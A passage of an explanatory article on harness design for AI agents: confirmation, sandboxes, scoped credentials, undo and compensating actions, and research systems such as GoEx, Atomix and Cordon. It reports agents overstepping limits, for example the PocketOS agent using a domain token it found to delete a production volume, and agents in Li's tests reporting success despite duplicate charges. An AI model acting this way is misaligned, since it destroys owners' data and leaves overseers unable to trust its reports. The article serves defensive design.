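At the other extreme, many developers of autonomous agents see confirmation as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, according to Model Context Protocol's March post. GoEx, a 2024 project led by Patil, lets calls run before a person reviews the results. Anthropic's staff take a middle course. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that almost everyone there uses auto mode, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

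The decision rule favors confirming only calls that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse. These have the largest *L*, and a reviewer who sees few dialogs is more likely to read them. Such calls are hard to identify in advance. Deletions are obvious candidates, but emailing private data is just as irreversible, and even a GET request can leak data. For an unfamiliar API, the harness could hold every write until someone has decided which endpoints the agent can safely call without confirmation.

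Asking a person to confirm a call works only if someone is there to answer. If an agent running overnight reaches a call that needs approval and no one is available, the harness has to either hold the call until someone returns or refuse it.

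## Limiting and undoing what a call can do

When nobody is available to approve a call, the harness could also let it run and have a person check the result later. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GOEX* that this is often the better arrangement, because people usually find it easier to judge a result than to judge code before it runs. Under their proposal, an agent can act without approval if the user can either undo the action or accept the worst outcome.

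Patil and colleagues concede that this doesn't suit every task. For an audit report, for example, it may be better to check the process. The results of a wrong API call can also be hard to judge. A calendar in the wrong time zone looks normal until someone misses a meeting. In the researchers' main example, a user asks an assistant to email the user's boss, but the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person instead. The user may well recognize the mistake at once but can't take the email back.

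### How GoEx works

GoEx is the software that Patil and colleagues built around this idea. It handles web API calls, database operations and changes to files. A request to send a Slack message goes through these steps:

1. GoEx searches the request for the names of services and finds "slack".
2. It fetches the Slack credential from a store on the user's own device. The credentials for other services, such as the user's bank, stay there.
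3. The model writes the code for the call. It sees only a stand-in for the credential, such as the path of the file that contains it.
4. GoEx runs the code in a container, an isolated environment with only the files and credentials that the call needs.
5. If the user wants to reverse the action, GoEx looks up the matching undo call in a table. If the table has none, the model writes one.
6. GoEx records whether the undo worked, for use the next time.

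Step 5 is the weak point because, as the researchers admit, an undo call written by a model isn't guaranteed to work. They describe their approach as letting the model be wrong at most once, but even one mistake may be too many when the call makes a payment or deletes something. A developer who needs more certainty can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to calls with a known undo. The agent still has to pass the right arguments, since deleting a Slack message reverses sending one only if the agent deletes the right message.

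For actions that can't be undone, GoEx relies on limiting the worst outcome, which the researchers call damage confinement. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. GoEx enforces this limit only through the choice of credential, so a request that mentions Slack unlocks everything the Slack credential permits. Because GoEx chooses credentials by matching text, a request to tell a colleague about the bank could presumably unlock the bank's credential as well.

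Databases allow a firmer guarantee that changes can be undone. GoEx can keep a database transaction open until the user decides, and the database then either makes all the changes permanent or discards them. Other users may have to wait in the meantime. Alternatively, the model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx first tests on a small artificial copy of the database. For files, GoEx uses Git in a similar way.

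Patil and colleagues released this software but report no measurements of it, not even how often an undo call written by a model works. They also proposed several features that they didn't build. One is for services to offer trial runs of their API calls. Another is to give each agent session an ID, so that a service could roll back everything the agent did in that session.

### Limits that apply before a call runs

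Limits have an advantage over undo because many of them work even if nobody notices a mistake. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent was working in staging when it found a token for managing domains and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data.

| Limit | How it works | Effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for certain operations | The server refuses every other kind of call | Would have prevented the loss, since a token for domains could not have deleted storage |
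| Credential for one environment | The server refuses calls that affect any other environment | Probably none, since a token for the live site's domains has to work in production |
| Separate test system | The agent works on a copy and has no access to the live system | Would have prevented the loss if the agent had been unable to reach a production token |
| Trial run | The service lists a call's effects without making them | Could have prevented the loss if a person or program had checked the list |
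| Spending cap | The service or harness refuses charges above a limit | None |
| Delayed deletion | The service keeps the data for a fixed time | Would not have stopped the call, but Crane could have canceled the deletion |

A credential limited to certain operations is the strongest of these protections, because the server enforces the limit whatever the agent believes. But the service has to offer such credentials, and Railway did not. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns that credentials for Prisma's hosted database can't be made read-only or limited to certain tables, so an agent that needs to look up one customer can also delete every customer's record. A developer can work around this by putting a small server between the agent and the API. That server holds the real credential and forwards only permitted calls. The workaround fails if the agent can find another credential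 on the machine.

The PocketOS agent already had a test system, so a test system isn't enough unless it also keeps the agent from reaching production. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announces sandboxes for coding agents, in which a user can save a checkpoint of the files and try several approaches in parallel. A user can also connect a sandbox to the private network where existing services and databases run. If the agent then deleted a customer record from a connected database, restoring the checkpoint would bring back the sandbox's files but not the record.

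Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, already offer trial runs. Terraform, the program involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion, offers one too by listing its planned changes before making them. The list didn't prevent the deletion because Grigorev had let the agent run the destructive step as well. At PocketOS, a trial run that identified the volume as part of production would have let the harness block the call under a fixed rule, without relying on the agent's judgment. The results of a trial run can become outdated if someone changes the data before the real call.

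A spending cap limits the loss from a mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake. With a cap of $100 a day, an agent could still charge a customer $40 twice by accident, but not three times. Delayed deletion protects against a call that deletes a record, but undoing an overwrite requires the service to keep old versions.

### Undoing a task with three writes

Suppose an agent is arranging a visit to Berlin, and its third write fails:

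1. It reserves a hotel room, which costs $20 to cancel.
2. It emails the host to say that the visitor will arrive on Monday.
3. It tries to buy the flight, but the flight has sold out.

The harness could restore a snapshot it saved before the task began. This works for anything the harness controls, such as files, its own database and the agent's record of the conversation, but it doesn't affect the hotel's database or the host's inbox. Restoring the agent's record can make things worse, because the restored record won't include the reservation and the agent may book a second room when it tries again.

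A second method is to run compensating actions, which are later calls meant to reverse earlier ones. Database researchers have called this pattern a saga since 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to groups of agents that plan and book trips. Each write *T* has a compensating action *C*, and when one write fails, the software compensates for the completed ones in reverse order:

```
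T1 reserve hotel → T2 email host → T3 buy flight (fails)

↓
                C1 cancel hotel  ←  C2 email a correction
```

The order is reversed because later writes often depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which others, so the agents can replan only the affected part of the trip. In this example, the user pays the $20 fee and the host receives two emails, the first of which is wrong.

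The third method is to hold every write until a final commit. The harness stores the three calls, checks them together at the end, and then sends them. This works well if the agent changes its plan or a check fails before the commit. But the harness can't detect that the flight has sold out until it tries to buy the ticket. If it sends the calls in their original order, it books the room and sends the email before the purchase fails. The agent also has no real confirmation number to put in the email, because the hotel hasn't received the request yet.

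It is better to treat reversible and irreversible writes differently. The agent can reserve the room immediately because it can cancel the reservation, but the harness should hold the email until the agent has booked the flight.

| Method | Hotel room after the failure | Email to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Still reserved | Sent |
| Compensate in reverse order | Canceled for $20 | Sent, then corrected |
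| Hold everything, then release in order | Reserved | Sent |
| Hold only the email | Canceled for $20 | Never sent |

### Results from Atomix and Cordon

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) automates the approach in the last row. For each tool, a developer writes about 17 lines of code that declare what a call affects and whether it is reversible. Atomix runs reversible calls immediately and holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole task is ready to commit. If the task fails, Atomix discards the held calls and compensates for those it has already run, starting with the most recent.

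The researchers compared this with simpler methods in two tests. One had 500 runs per method in which the task failed or was abandoned, so its email should never have been sent. In the other, GPT-4.1 handled customer-service tasks for an online shop, with 30 tasks in each condition and random faults in 10% or 30% of calls. A task counted as cleanly completed only if it left no duplicates or unwanted changes.

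| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 | Clean completions, 10% faults | Clean completions, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | 27% | 0% |
| Compensating actions | 400 | 37% | 7% |
| Restore a snapshot and replay | 200 | 63% | 53% |
| Atomix | 0 | 73% | 57% |

Atomix's perfect score for emails mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since a held email can't leave before the commit. It also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. These results depend on the developer declaring the tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails got through. Two other methods also blocked every unwanted email once they were set up specifically for the email tool, but they needed more code per tool.

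The difference in clean completions between Atomix and restoring a snapshot is small enough to be chance. Compensating actions may have scored low partly because of the test's design, since reversing a failed attempt doesn't complete the task. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote all the competing versions themselves. They found a similar ranking with GPT-5 on websites and Claude Sonnet 4 on computer tasks, but tested no model released in 2026. Atomix added 7.7 microseconds per step, which is negligible for a call that takes at least 50 milliseconds.

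*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of what an agent does. It puts file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can see but other programs can't, and calls to outside services in an outbox. Before committing anything, it examines the task as a whole, so it can catch a leak even when each step looks routine. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, write a summary that includes the key, and put the summary in a Slack message.

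The agent in their tests ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, it caused the harmful effect in all 45 workflows with risks of this kind. The researchers' versions of existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Since the researchers designed both the workflows and Cordon's rules, the perfect score is little evidence of how Cordon would handle risks they didn't anticipate. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, the completion rate with Cordon stayed about the same.

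Cordon's file recovery was also more thorough than Git's. In 15 trials, it undid a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. An ordinary Git restore took 11 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more aggressive Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

When someone approved every risky task, the average run took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, compared with 25.6 without it. Chen and colleagues report that runs were about a quarter faster with Cordon if the wait for approval is excluded, but part of that saving came from stopping risky runs early.

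An outbox doesn't work well for many chains of API calls. For example, an agent may need a new calendar's ID to add an event, but it can't get the ID until Cordon sends the call that creates the calendar. Atomix avoids this by running reversible calls immediately, but other people can then see changes that it may later reverse. After Cordon releases a call to an outside service, it can't take the call back and keeps only a record to help with compensation.

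### APIs that publish an undo operation

Atomix needs a developer who knows how to reverse each call, and an agent working with an unfamiliar API has no such developer. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose that the API's provider supply this knowledge. For each operation, the provider would write an undo operation where one is possible. Each response would then include an "undo context" with the conditions for using it. The proposal doesn't fix a format, but a hotel's response might look like this:

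```
{
  "reservation": "R-771",
  "undo": {
    "call": "DELETE /reservations/R-771",
    "deadline": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z",
    "fee": "20 USD"
  }
}
```

The conditions for undoing a call would vary by service. One service might allow an undo only for a limited time, a cloud provider might shut down a machine without refunding the payment, and others might offer no undo. A service that calls several others would combine their conditions. For example, a travel agency that can cancel the hotel until 6 p.m. and the flight until noon the next day would tell the agent that the whole trip can be cancelled until 6 p.m.

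A harness could use this information to let a call with a free undo and a long deadline run, but ask a person to confirm a call with no undo. It could also warn the user shortly before an undo deadline. However, the harness would have to trust the provider's description, just as it has to trust the labels on MCP tools. The undo is itself an API call, so it can also time out or fail. Gyawali and colleagues present this as an idea for future APIs and haven't tested it.

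### Whether agents can reverse their own actions

UndoBench tests whether agents recover when a write fails or its reply gets lost. Despite its name, it doesn't measure undoing calls. Sah and colleagues left out snapshots because nobody can take a snapshot of someone else's payment service, and compensating actions because their test gave the agents no ready-made undo operations.

The researchers tested a version of EvoUndo, their system for making agents' actions recoverable, without undo operations or any way to check the service's state, so it could do little except retry. With two small Llama models, it recovered from lost replies in 44% of the cases where the agent could do the task when no fault occurred, compared with 43% for simple retries. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the corresponding figures were 22% and 21%. This shows that a local log of calls achieves little by itself,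 but it isn't a fair test of undo.

In four of the benchmark's tasks, a write stopped halfway and retries never worked. When the software checked the service before each retry, agents recovered reliably in one task, where the check showed that a new server was already running and the agent only had to redirect traffic to it. They never recovered in the other three. In one of those, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and nothing removed it. Sah and colleagues conclude that an agent needs repair actions it is allowed to take, as well as a view of the damage. This conflicts with narrow credentials, because an agent whose token can create records but not delete them cannot clean up after itself.

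The tests of SagaLLM don't settle the question either. Chang and Geng used planning puzzles instead of live bookings, with models from early 2025. In one puzzle, Claude 3.7 had to revise a Thanksgiving schedule after a flight delay, and its new schedule left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. This result supports their case for tracking constraints in separate software, but it doesn't show whether an agent can cancel a hotel room correctly.

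A cleanup can also do more damage than the original mistake, as happened at DataTalks.Club. One of Li's tasks tests for this by having the agent refund a duplicate charge and checking whether it also refunded the original.

Compensating actions that developers write in advance can fail too, so the harness should record which ones did. When Mohammadi and colleagues made some compensating actions fail in a simulation, Atomix identified every task that had left effects behind. With this tracking switched off, it wrongly reported 36 of 600 tasks as having left none.

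### Effects that nobody can take back

Holding an email until the commit protects against a task that fails, but not against one that succeeds with the wrong address. In GoEx's example, the assistant would complete the task, and the harness would release the email to the wrong person. Atomix has a place for a final check before the commit but leaves the check to the developer. That is a good moment to ask a person to review the finished email and the real bookings in a single dialog. Once a message has gone out, the only remedy is to send a correction.

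No call can reverse the disclosure of data. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can stop further access by replacing it, but can't recover anything that someone has already copied. Disabling the old password can also be a separate step. Datta gives instructions for Prisma customers after an October 2026 security incident at Railway, in which an intruder may have read stored passwords and keys. Creating a new database password in Prisma doesn't disable the old one, so a customer who stopped at that step would still be exposed. It is safer to keep secrets out of the agent's reach, as GoEx does with its stand-in credentials.

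Payments are easier to reverse, but a refund doesn't restore the original situation. The customer may have been short of money in the meantime, and some fees aren't refundable. A spending cap limits this harm better than reversing the payment does.

Other people may also act on a change before anyone reverses it. Suppose an agent moves a meeting by mistake, and a colleague buys a train ticket for the new time. Restoring the old time corrects the calendar but leaves the colleague with a useless ticket. Gyawali and colleagues suggest using version numbers to detect when someone has edited the same file since the agent's change. This would prevent the undo from silently overwriting newer work, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had bought a ticket. They note that software can depend on a change too, since removing one package can break another that was installed later and needs it. Atomix can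 make other agents wait for a change to become final, but only if they also use Atomix. A short delay before changes take effect would help with people too, but it would slow the work.

The hardest case is a mistake that nobody notices in time. Gyawali and colleagues want users to be able to undo changes to their files long afterwards. Their design changes files directly but keeps the old versions until disk space runs low, so users could reverse one old operation and keep the later ones. It would also give them a short summary of every file that a command added, changed or deleted. A harness could produce a similar summary of API calls from its own log. This would be more reliable than the agent's account, because agents in Li's tests usually reported success even after a duplicate.

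Keeping deleted data longer costs money and preserves data that a user deleted for privacy. For data on someone else's server, the provider decides how long a deletion can be undone. Even Railway's 48-hour window can be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and a company closed for the weekend will discover the loss on Monday morning.
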